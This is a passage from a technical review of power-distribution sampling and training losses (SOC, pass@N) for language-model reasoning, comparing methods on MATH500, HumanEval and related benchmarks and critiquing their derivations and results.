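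$$\frac{p(v \mid s)^\alpha}{q(v \mid s)} = \sum_w p(w \mid s)^\alpha,$$

which is larger the more certain the model is about the next token. In the four-sequence example, a particle that starts with a ends up with eight times the weight of one that starts with b. That is exactly what it takes to turn low temperature's 16% for ab into the power distribution's 61%. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the sampler deletes light ones and copies heavy ones. It runs up to 17.6 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings.

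Zhou and colleagues keep Metropolis–Hastings but change where it restarts. Solutions contain a few decisions, such as the choice of proof method, followed by many tokens that carry them out. A random restart usually comes too late to change the decision. Their sampler favours positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, choosing them with probability proportional to the fourth power of the increase. In a test on MATH500, regenerating from large jumps produced about 63 different answers per 100 attempts, compared with 47 from small ones. An extra factor in the acceptance rule keeps the power distribution as the target.

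They also prove that their sampler has an advantage over random restarts on an idealised tree of roughly equally probable solutions. The number of steps their sampler needs grows with the number of decisions in a solution. With random restarts, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to $T/b$, where $T$ is the solution's length in tokens and $b$ is the position of the first decision. If a 600-token solution makes its first decision at token 10, random restarts need on the order of 60 steps or more to revisit that decision.

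Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, use the same signal mainly to save time. Their program skips blocks where the model was confident about every token. In the other blocks, it restarts shortly before an uncertain token and tries five continuations at once. On MATH500, a version that can revise the whole text reached 75.8% and ran 1.1 to 4.5 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings, depending on the threshold for skipping. A version that revises only the current block reached 75.4% and ran 3.5 to 8.5 times faster. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Guo and colleagues picked the best of four thresholds on the test problems. In eight repeated runs, the improvement over Metropolis–Hastings was statistically significant on MATH500 but not on the other two benchmarks.

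Zhou and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they ran the main methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaged the results over eight runs. They wrote their own versions of the rollout and particle methods.

| Sampler | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | Cost reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 68.3% | 55.8% | 33.1% | Same as plain sampling |
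| Metropolis–Hastings, random restarts | 73.1% | 59.8% | 32.4% | 8.8 times the tokens of plain sampling |
| Rollout estimates | 78.2% | 51.2% | 32.5% | Over 10 times less waiting than Metropolis–Hastings |
| Particles | 78.9% | 55.2% | 32.0% | Up to 17.6 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings |
| Metropolis–Hastings, entropy restarts | 79.0% | 59.9% | 34.1% | Same number of steps as random restarts |

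The three newer methods score nearly the same on MATH500, about ten points above low-temperature sampling. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, every sampler scores within about a point of low temperature, and on programming the rollout and particle methods score below it. Zenn and Geiping likewise found no reliable gain across benchmarks.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. For the particle method on the same model and benchmark, Guo and colleagues list 74.2%, Xiao and colleagues list 76.2%, and Zhou and colleagues measured 78.9%. That spread is larger than most differences between methods.

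### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Metropolis–Hastings, rollout estimates and the particle method would all sample from the power distribution exactly if they had unlimited computation. Talwar and colleagues argue that with realistic amounts they come nowhere near it, and simply keep the most probable text they come across. (Guo and colleagues' sampler would not be exact even with unlimited computation, because it skips blocks and leaves a correction out of its acceptance rule.)

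The particle method's effective sample size measures how many particles carry a meaningful share of the weight. At $\alpha = 4$, it fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and by the end the particles shared only six distinct beginnings. The likelihoods of the finished solutions hardly changed with $\alpha$, although a larger exponent should make them more probable.

Rollout estimates have a similar weakness. If two completions differ by 10 in log-probability, their terms in the average for $\zeta$ differ by a factor of $e^{30}$ at $\alpha = 4$. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the most probable rollout. A jackknife correction does not help, because it reduces bias and the problem is variance.

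Talwar and colleagues found that with larger exponents, Metropolis–Hastings accepted few changes that didn't increase likelihood, so it got stuck. The same problem could explain two of Karan and Du's results. Accuracy was stable for any $\alpha$ above 2, which they took as a sign of robustness, but a sampler that mostly moves towards more probable text would also be insensitive to $\alpha$. Accuracy also stopped improving after about ten repetitions per block, which could mean that the sampler had reached its target distribution or that it was stuck.

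As a test, Talwar and colleagues replaced the particle weights with a simple rule. They ran several low-temperature samples in parallel and, at regular intervals, kept and copied the partial solutions with the highest sequence scores. This recreated most of the particle method's gains. The rule is essentially a beam search over sampled stretches of text, so most of the gains do not depend on sampling from the power distribution.

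Other evidence is mixed. Tomihari and Sato got 75.6% on MATH500 by choosing the most probable of four low-temperature samples, slightly above Karan and Du's 74.8%, using about half as many tokens. But when Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N selection at least as many tokens as their own sampler, it did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. Their version chose only among finished solutions, by average log-probability, whereas the rule of Talwar and colleagues drops weak attempts before they are finished. This difference may explain the disagreement.

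Better samplers might still bring larger gains if the power distribution is a good target. Talwar and colleagues tested this by training a model to match the distribution more closely, but the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) also takes this approach.

### A different exponent for each problem

The best exponent $\alpha$ varies between problems, so Xiao and colleagues built a sampler that adapts it. Ideally, the sampler would raise $\alpha$ when correct solutions are more probable than wrong ones and lower it otherwise. Because correctness isn't known during sampling, it uses agreement as a substitute.

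The method starts at $\alpha = 4$ and draws four power samples. For each one, it computes the share of the other samples with the same answer, $v_i$, and a standardised sequence score, $z_i$. The update is

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - \bar v)\, z_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples at the current exponent and $\alpha$ always stays between 1 and 8. The exponent rises if popular answers come from probable solutions and falls if they come from improbable ones. After at most 12 samples, the method takes a majority vote among those drawn at the final exponent.

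With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the adaptive method reached 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler. The comparison is unfair because the adaptive method votes over up to 12 samples, while Karan and Du's result uses one power sample. If each power sample takes 8.8 times the tokens of a plain one, 12 take roughly a hundred times as many. A vote over 12 power samples at a fixed exponent would have shown what adapting $\alpha$ adds. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 58.5% with a budget of four samples to 64.6% with 16, but the larger budget allows both more adjustments and more samples to choose from.

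Relying on agreement between samples is also risky on the problems where help matters most. If most samples share a wrong answer and the solutions leading to it are probable, the method raises $\alpha$ and makes that answer more common.

### Voting over sharpened solutions

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang and colleagues also examined why sharpening can make correct solutions more probable and still cause a vote to pick the wrong answer. In a representative setting, moving from the ordinary distribution to $\alpha = 4$ raised the typical probability of a correct solution from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by 13.2 percentage points to trailing it by 7.2.

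They trace the problem to two causes, one of which is coverage. A correct answer with many moderately probable solutions can lose to a wrong answer with a single very probable one. Pass@N can't reveal this because it needs only one correct solution.

The other cause is what they call dose. The same exponent changes some distributions far more than others, and for $\alpha$ close to 1 the change is approximately

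$$D(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{(\alpha - 1)^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}_p[\log p(y)].$$

If the log-probabilities of solutions have a standard deviation of 2 on one problem and 10 on another, the second distribution changes 25 times as much by this measure.

Their main experiments reweighted the same eight ordinary samples by $p(y)^{\alpha - 1}$ instead of running a power sampler. With unlimited samples, this would match a vote over power samples. At $\alpha = 4$, however, a solution whose log-probability is 5 higher than another's gets about 3.3 million times the weight, so with only eight samples the vote usually returns the answer of the most probable one.

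Their remedy, SoftSat, replaces the log-probability with the solution's rank $u$ among the samples, scaled so that the most probable has $u = 1$. Each solution's weight is then, apart from some rescaling and limits,

$$\exp\left[1 - \left(1 - \min\left\{\frac{u}{0.75},\, 1\right\}\right)^2\right].$$

Using ranks keeps the adjustment similar in size for every problem, and all solutions with $u \geq 0.75$ get the same weight. The table shows the largest loss from power weights, a more typical loss, and the largest gain.

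| Benchmark and model | One sample | Plain vote over 8 | Power weights | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench (mathematics), Nemotron 4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| PHYSICS, Ministral 8B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| BigCodeBench (programming), Qwen3.5 9B | 34.4% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

In the first row, power weights do worse than a single random sample, so the most probable of the eight solutions must often have been bad. Length bias could explain this, since the weights depend on unnormalised sequence scores, but Yang and colleagues did not test for it.

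SoftSat avoids these losses mainly by staying close to a plain vote. With eight samples, its largest weight is at most about twice its smallest. It beat the plain vote in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one, and never differed from it by more than 1.5 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared reweighting with actual power sampling on 1,118 questions, and the two methods chose the same answer 99.55% of the time. The reweighted solutions came from a run of the particle method, which had already done most of the sharpening, so this agreement does not show that reweighting eight ordinary samples is a good substitute for a power sampler.

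### Keeping the particles different

Resampling is another reason particle methods lose variety, as *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also notes. Each resampling step makes all the weights equal by deleting low-weight particles and copying high-weight ones. A deleted particle might have led to the correct answer, since its weight reflected only the model's probabilities so far.

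*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler rule from statistics called Chopthin, which lets the weights stay unequal within limits. The rule computes a threshold $a$ from the current weights. A particle with a weight $w$ below $a$ survives with probability $w/a$, and if it survives, its weight rises to $a$. Particles with weights from $a$ to about $2.9a$ stay unchanged, and heavier ones are split into equal parts. No weight ends up more than 5.83 times another, and a light particle is never more likely to be dropped than under the usual rule.

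On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this left an average of 15.2 different solutions among 32 particles, compared with 13.0. The final particles included a correct answer more often in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

The usual way to pick an answer wastes this variety, because it draws one particle in proportion to its weight and rarely selects low-weight particles. Ahmadi and colleagues instead use a vote that merges identical solutions, groups equivalent answers, and returns the answer with the most distinct solutions behind it. Two programs count as equivalent if they behave the same way on a set of generated test inputs.

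| Resampling | Choice of answer | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of all 15 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Draw by weight | 77.0% | 55.7% |
| Usual | Vote | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Chopthin | Draw by weight | 78.0% | 56.3% |
| Chopthin | Vote | 81.4% | 58.1% |

On average, voting adds 1.6 to 1.8 points and Chopthin adds 0.6 to 0.9. The paper's tables don't include a plain vote over 32 independent samples, so we can't tell whether using particles improves on that simpler method.

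For one of the three models, Qwen3-4B, the particle methods did not beat a single ordinary sample on MATH500 or AIME. This model had already been through post-training. One ordinary sample from it solved 82.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 79.0% for the usual particle method and 81.8% for Chopthin with voting. On the AIME competition problems, the ordinary sample scored 18.9% and both particle methods scored 15.6%. The final particles for MATH500 contained a correct answer on 84.8% of the problems, so part of the shortfall there comes from how the answer was chosen from them.

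## Training experiments: changing the loss on demonstrations

Training methods built around a search are older than large language models. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (Wiseman and Rush, 2016) ran beam search during training and penalised the model whenever the reference text dropped out of the beam. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) brought minimum risk training to neural translation, sampling whole translations and moving probability towards those that resemble the reference. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) had a fine-tuned model write several candidates, then trained it to give the better ones higher sequence scores. All of these methods need text from the model itself, so they take more computation than SFT. Recent work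 on reasoning has tried changes that take less computation because they need only the demonstrations and the model's own probabilities.

### Losses built around a search

Wiseman and Rush removed the softmax from their model, so that each new token gets a raw score $f$ that ranks the whole text up to that point. With a beam of $K$ partial texts, the reference prefix must score at least 1 higher than the lowest-ranked of them, $\hat y^{(K)}$. If it does not, the loss at that step is

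$$\Delta \cdot \big[\,1 - f(y^*_t) + f(\hat y^{(K)}_t)\,\big],$$

where $\Delta$ reflects how serious the mistake is, and the search restarts from the reference prefix. At the last step the reference has to beat every rival. The method failed from a random start, so Wiseman and Rush first trained the model on likelihood in the usual way. With a training beam of 6, their program processed 1,458 tokens a second, compared with 13,038 for ordinary training.

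The table gives BLEU scores on a task in which the model puts the shuffled words of a sentence back in order.

| Training | Greedy | Beam 5 | Beam 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 26.1 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| Search, training beam 2 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| Search, training beam 6 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Search, training beam 11 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 34.9 |

Training with a wider beam improved results when the decoder also used a wide beam, but it made greedy decoding worse. The newer experiments below show the same trade-off between decoders.

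Minimum risk training replaces the likelihood of the reference with an expected loss over a set $S$ of sampled translations:

$$\sum_{y \in S} \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}\; \Delta(y, y^*).$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far a translation is from the reference, for example by negative BLEU, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the average concentrates on probable translations. Shen and colleagues found that about 100 samples per sentence were enough. Unlike the likelihood loss, this loss distinguishes a nearly right alternative from a useless one.

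Zhao and colleagues work directly on the ranking. For two candidates, of which $\hat y_+$ is closer to the reference than $\hat y_-$, their best-performing loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - \log p(\hat y_+ \mid x) + \log p(\hat y_- \mid x)\big).$$

The loss is zero once the better candidate's sequence score is higher by at least the margin $\beta$. The tests were mainly on summarisation. After this training, output quality kept rising up to 20 candidates, the most tested, while models with fine-tuning alone got worse beyond a certain number. Leaving out length normalisation lowered the fine-tuned models' average score by 5.2% and the calibrated models' by only about 0.1%. The decoder had not changed, so the decline with wide beams on these tasks must have come largely from how the model ranked candidates. In mathematics, however, closeness to a reference is a poor guide to which candidate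 is better, for the same reason that similar wording is a poor basis for choosing between proofs.

*BEAR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a recent descendant of these methods that addresses only search errors. It trains language models to recommend products by writing out their titles. In one example, the title "Bocchi the Rock!" has a probability of 23%, the highest of any item, but its first token has only 25%. Two other first tokens have 45% and 30%, so a beam of width 2 drops the best title at the first step. On two of the paper's datasets, beam search pruned 88% and 84% of the correct items that ranked in the top ten by total probability.

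Simulating beam search during training took over 4.45 times as long as SFT. Yang and colleagues instead add a loss term that pushes every token of the correct title into the top $B$ tokens at its position, where $B$ is the beam width. The title must meet this condition to stay in the beam, though meeting it does not guarantee that the title will stay. Failure to meet it explained more than 70% of the pruning. Their method improved on the strongest alternatives by 12.5% on average. The gain depends on the most probable title usually being the right one to return, which is often not the case for the most probable worked solution.

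### Supervised Optimism Correction

Zhang and colleagues proposed Supervised Optimism Correction (SOC) in April 2025 to make beam search work for mathematical reasoning. They describe text generation as a game in which each token is a move and the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the value of a move is the total reward that a player can expect after making it. Zhang and colleagues read the logits as such values. Write $q(s, v)$ for the logit of token $v$ after the text $s$, and

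$$V(s) = \log \sum_v \exp q(s, v)$$

for the value of the text itself. The log-probability of a token is then $q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$, and regrouping the terms of the sequence score gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid s_t) = q(s_T, y_T) - V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

With no reward before the end, the value of a move should equal the value of the position it leads to, so $q(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1})$ and every term of the last sum is zero. Since $V(s_1)$ depends only on the problem, only the latest token's logit would then distinguish the candidates in a beam.

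Zhang and colleagues draw the following conclusion. In contexts that the demonstrations hardly cover, logits may be too high by accident. Beam search keeps the candidates with the highest logits and so collects these errors. (Dalal and colleagues have the same worry about noisy scores of any kind.) The remedy is to raise the values of the contexts that the demonstrations do cover, through an extra term in the loss:

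$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \Big[\log p(y^*_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\, V(s_t)\Big].$$

The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.2$.

### The gap in the value argument

The weak step is the equation $q(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all the logits after a given text changes $V$ for that text but leaves the probabilities and the SFT loss unchanged. Minimizing the SFT loss therefore does not enforce the equation. The work on energy-based models showed that every next-token model has logits that satisfy it, but they are one choice among infinitely many that give the same probabilities.

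In the four-sequence example, the logits from the theory section satisfy it. The last logit of ab is 3.69 and $V(s_1)$ is 4.61, which gives the correct sequence score of −0.92. For ba, 3.40 − 4.61 gives −1.20, which is also correct. Adding 2 to both logits that follow b leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the formula then gives ba a score of 0.80, which is impossible for a log-probability, and ranks it above ab. Beam search would still return ab because it adds up log-probabilities, which the shift does not change.

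Other papers on the same idea handle this point more carefully. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that the logits after SFT equal values plus an unknown constant for each context. To use $V$ as a measure of how good a text is, they explicitly assume that these constants vary less between contexts than the values do. *ShiQ* (2025) uses a separate loss to make a model's logits satisfy a Bellman equation.

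*Beyond Imitation* (2025) and *LC-ERD* (2026) make the equation true by definition. They work backwards from the logits to a reward, in effect defining the reward for a token as $q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. Any set of logits then counts as a set of values for some reward. But the rewards before the end are no longer zero, so the sum does not reduce to the latest logit, and that logit does not decide the search. In Wiseman and Rush's beam-search training, the latest raw score does decide the search, because their loss trains it to rank whole texts.

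The supporting theorem is meant to show that the extra term brings the values of neighbouring texts closer together, as they should be when rewards come only at the end. A separate problem is that its proof minimises $-\log V$, whereas the loss contains $-V$. If the values are treated as free numbers, as in the proof, a gradient step on $-V$ raises them all by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same.

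The combined loss also has no minimum. For a single token it is

$$-q(s, y^*) + (1 - \lambda)\, V(s),$$

and adding $c$ to every logit lowers it by $\lambda c$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, raising all logits by 10 reduces the loss by 2 without changing a single prediction. A run that stops after a limited number of steps can still produce a good model, but the loss has no optimum that could explain why.

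SOC may still work, but uniform shifts in the logits don't affect beam search, so any benefit must come from changes in the differences between logits.

### How the extra term changes confidence

The calculation below is not in the paper. It treats each logit as a number that moves freely against the gradient of the loss. Under SFT, the logit of token $v$ then changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{1}[v = y^*] - p_v, \qquad \text{and under SOC at the rate} \qquad \mathbb{1}[v = y^*] - (1 - \lambda)\, p_v.$$

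Suppose the demonstration's token has a probability of 0.9 and the next most likely token has 0.05. Under SFT, the demonstration token's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 and the other token's logit falls at 0.05, so the margin between them grows at 0.15. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the demonstration token's logit rises at 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and the other's falls at 0.04, so the margin grows at 0.32, more than twice as fast.

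For a demonstration token with probability $p$ and a rival with probability $r$, the margin grows at the rate

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)(p - r).$$

The SFT gradient shrinks toward zero as the model's probability for the demonstration approaches 1. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows this decline in training runs. SOC keeps widening the margin at a rate of $\lambda$, however high that probability already is.

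The extra term does not single out the demonstration's token. It raises every logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so it strengthens whichever token is in the lead. If the demonstration's token has a probability of 0.05 and a rival has 0.9, the margin closes at a rate of 1.85 under SFT and only 1.68 under SOC. In this calculation, the term on its own can only lower the entropy of a next-token distribution, because its contribution to the rate of change is

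$$-\lambda\, \mathrm{Cov}_p(p_v, \log p_v),$$

and $\log p_v$ is always larger where $p_v$ is larger. Zhang and colleagues start their derivation from an objective that rewards high entropy, so the term works against their own starting point.

A real network shares its parameters across all contexts, so its logits do not move independently. The calculation shows which direction the loss pushes the model at each training position, but not how confident the trained model becomes on new problems. The paper does not report that confidence.

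### Results against both baselines

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two datasets. The smaller dataset has 2,800 solutions to the hardest problems in the MATH training set, and the larger has 10,300 complete solutions from Step-DPO-10K. They evaluated the models with greedy decoding and beam search of width 5 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GAOKAO, a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions in English. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset, where SOC gained most.

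| Training | Decoder | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GAOKAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Beam | 58.7% | 8.8% | 33.0% |
| None (base model) | Greedy | 85.3% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| SFT | Beam | 54.7% | 41.4% | 28.6% |
| SFT | Greedy | 87.3% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| SOC | Beam | 87.9% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| SOC | Greedy | 86.7% | 53.4% | 49.1% |

The paper highlights SOC's gains over SFT when both use beam search, which are 33.2 points on GSM8K, 19.0 on MATH-500 and 22.8 on GAOKAO. But greedy decoding is a better baseline for SFT, because it is far more accurate than beam search and takes about a fifth of the computation. Compared with greedy SFT, SOC with beam search gains 0.6 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH-500 and loses 0.5 on GAOKAO. The MATH-500 gain is suggestive at best, because the benchmark has only 500 problems. The paper does not include a vote over five samples, which would take about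 as much computation as the beam search.

Averages over the three benchmarks show how the result varies with model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | SFT, beam | SOC, beam | SFT, greedy | SOC, greedy | Base model, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, smaller | 32.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 29.4% |
| 1.5B, larger | 39.3% | 41.1% | 37.0% | 37.4% | 29.4% |
| 3B, smaller | 40.9% | 49.1% | 53.7% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
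| 3B, larger | 54.5% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| 7B, smaller | 55.3% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| 7B, larger | 41.6% | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.1% | 62.4% |

Under beam search, SOC beats SFT in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, by 7.4 points on average. Most of this gain offsets the points that SFT loses under beam search. Five combinations account for about four fifths of the total gain, and in each of them, switching from greedy decoding to beam search lowered the SFT model's score by 11.7 to 32.6 points. SOC with beam search scores higher than SFT with greedy decoding in ten combinations, the same in one and lower in seven, with an average gain of 0.7 points.

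With the smaller dataset, SOC lowered the 3B model's greedy accuracy from 76.3% to 69.4% on GSM8K, from 43.4% to 36.0% on MATH-500 and from 41.3% to 31.7% on GAOKAO. Beam search did not make up for the drop on any of the three. On average, the 3B and 7B models did better with greedy decoding and no fine-tuning than with beam search after SOC fine-tuning on the smaller dataset. SOC lowered greedy accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations, usually by less than three points.

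With the larger dataset, the strength of the term made little difference to the 7B model, whose average under beam search was 66.7% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 66.6% at 0.2 and 65.7% at 0.3. Half the usual strength was therefore enough to get the full improvement. With the smaller dataset, 0.1 had no effect on the 7B model's average and 0.2 added 1.6 points.

### Could length or format explain the collapse?

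Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor beam search results to inflated values in badly supervised contexts. If that were the only cause, more demonstrations should improve beam accuracy. They did for the 3B model, but for the 7B model, the larger dataset lowered beam accuracy on GSM8K from 79.9% to 54.7% while raising greedy accuracy from 84.0% to 87.3%.

Length bias is a plausible alternative explanation, because the search ranks candidates by sequence score without length normalisation. Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, which gives it a score of −10.3. An output that states an answer with no working and scores −8 ranks above it. If training raises each of the 200 probabilities to 0.98, the correct solution's score becomes −4.0 and it ranks first, even if the short output still scores −8.

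This account fits the results without requiring overestimated values. Raising the probability of tokens that already rank first gives long solutions a much better total score in beam search, but it does not affect greedy decoding, which depends only on how the tokens rank. The opposite failure is also possible, because a repetitive loop can keep a good score until it reaches the 2,048-token limit without stating an answer.

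Output format may also have affected the results. The 7B base model solved 54.6% of MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding and 8.8% with beam search. Fine-tuning on the 2,800 solutions raised beam search accuracy to 41.0% but lowered greedy accuracy to 47.2%. This pattern would be expected if many of the base model's most probable outputs were incomplete or did not give an answer in the required form. One of the two prompts asks for a boxed answer, but its worked examples end with sentences such as "The answer is 6." Zhang and colleagues reported the prompt that worked better for SFT and reused it for SOC, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but different rows of the results table may use different prompts.

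The paper doesn't report output lengths, so the cause is still unknown. Measuring the lengths, counting the outputs without a final answer and repeating the search with a length-normalised score would do much to identify it. If normalisation alone made the SFT model's beam results as good as its greedy ones, changing the decoder would provide most of SOC's benefit without retraining.

### When confidence hurts

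*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), published two months earlier, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about confidence. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems and measured pass@N on 500 others. In the first experiment, the model learned to give the final answer without any working.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
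|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training raised accuracy with a single attempt but made it much lower with several hundred attempts. The probability of the model's greedy answer rose with every epoch, yet only a small share of its very confident answers were correct. Once a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, further samples mostly repeat it. Easy problems made this worse late in the first epoch, when a training step on MATH's easiest problems raised the test loss for pass@256, although the same kind of step had lowered it early on.

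These figures exaggerate how well the model can reason. It writes no working and gets thousands of tries, so many of its successes will be lucky guesses at a number. The decline in the table is therefore partly due to its guesses becoming less varied.

How much confidence is best depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a problem has two candidate answers, which are correct with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. With one attempt, the model should always give the first. With $N$ attempts and a verifier, the best share $a$ for the first answer satisfies

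$$\frac{a}{1 - a} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/(N-1)},$$

which gives 60% for two attempts and 51% for 16. This is the two-answer case of bounds that Chen and colleagues prove for any number of answers.

### A loss for pass@N

If $p$ is the probability of the demonstration, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ samples is $1 - (1-p)^N$. Chen and colleagues take the negative logarithm of that chance as the loss:

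$$\ell_N = -\log\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big).$$

For $N = 1$ this is the SFT loss. For larger $N$, differentiating it gives the SFT gradient multiplied by a factor

$$F = \frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}.$$

| Probability of the demonstration | $F$ for $N = 1$ | $F$ for $N = 16$ | $F$ for $N = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | almost 0 |
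| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |

Demonstrations that the model is unlikely to produce get nearly the full SFT gradient. Once a demonstration's probability passes roughly $1/N$, its gradient fades, and training concentrates on the other problems. Chen and colleagues also replace examples whose factor is below 0.3 with new ones, so that each batch still contains enough problems to learn from.

When answering directly, models trained this way were less confident. For each $N$, pass@N was highest when the training value was close to $N$. Models trained for large $N$ did poorly with few samples.

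For worked solutions, the loss should use the probability of the final answer, summed over all lines of reasoning. Chen and colleagues estimate this probability by sampling. The table compares SFT with this loss for $N = 64$.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 epoch | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| pass@64 loss, 1 epoch | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| SFT, 5 epochs | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
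| pass@64 loss, 5 epochs | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

After five epochs, the new loss scores 3.4 points higher than SFT at 64 attempts and 2.1 points lower at one. The standard errors are about 0.6 and 0.1 points, so both differences are well outside the noise. But SFT itself did little damage here. Its pass@64 went from 61.7% after three epochs to 60.9% after five, which is within the noise, and the model's confidence in its most likely answer rose much less than in the first experiment. The steep decline seen in that experiment therefore applies mainly to models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

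Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Applying the loss to complete proofs raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark only from 37.4% to 38.7%, with about 4,000 attempts per theorem. They then applied it to single steps. A setting of 8, for example, stops training from raising a step's probability far above one eighth, so about eight options remain likely at every step. The resulting wide search trees suit short proofs, but a long proof becomes unlikely because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Four steps at one eighth each already have a combined probability of about 1 in 4,000.

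On theorems from Lean's mathematical library, the best single setting reached 56.5%, compared with 55.6% for SFT. With 2,000 test theorems, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the difference could be chance. Combining the SFT model with four models trained at different settings reached 62.2%, while the SFT model alone with five times as many attempts reached 57.0%. That gain is much larger than the standard error, but some of it may come simply from using five models instead of one. Combining five SFT models from separate training runs would have shown how much the loss contributes.

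### Opposite needs of the two decoders

The two new losses have opposite effects. The table applies the earlier calculation to a single-token answer and shows how fast the margin between the demonstration and its main rival grows.

| Probability of demonstration | Probability of rival | SFT | SOC, $\lambda = 0.2$ | pass@16 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.0002 |
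| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 | almost 0 |

SOC's updates are largest, relative to SFT's, where the model is already right and confident. The pass@16 loss has almost no effect there and mainly affects demonstrations the model would otherwise miss.

Each choice suits its decoder. Beam search returns only the highest-scoring text it finds, so a correct solution with a probability of 10% is useless if the search also finds a wrong one with 11%. Slight uncertainty at each token also accumulates over hundreds of tokens, so a short wrong output can outscore a long correct one. More confidence in the right tokens helps with both problems. With 64 independent samples and a verifier, a probability of 10% is almost as good as certainty, because the correct solution appears at least once with a probability of 99.9%. Raising the 10% to 90% would add practically nothing, whereas raising another problem's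 correct solution from 0.1% to 2% would lift that problem's pass@64 from 6% to 73%.

The pass@N loss needs no verifier during training on direct answers, but users need one at test time to benefit from it, and a user who takes a single sample gets the lower pass@1. SOC is designed for a decoder that needs no verifier, although greedy decoding of an SFT model already does nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues did not measure pass@N after SOC, and Chen and colleagues did not test beam search after training with the pass@N loss, so the prediction that each method hurts performance in the other's setting is untested.

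### Does SFT always narrow the model?

Chen and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the likelihood loss, and *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that this loss makes a model converge on a single path. The data matter at least as much as the loss. If each problem has only one demonstration, repeated over several epochs, nothing in the training set shows that other solutions are acceptable, and a model that fits the data perfectly will give all its probability to that demonstration.

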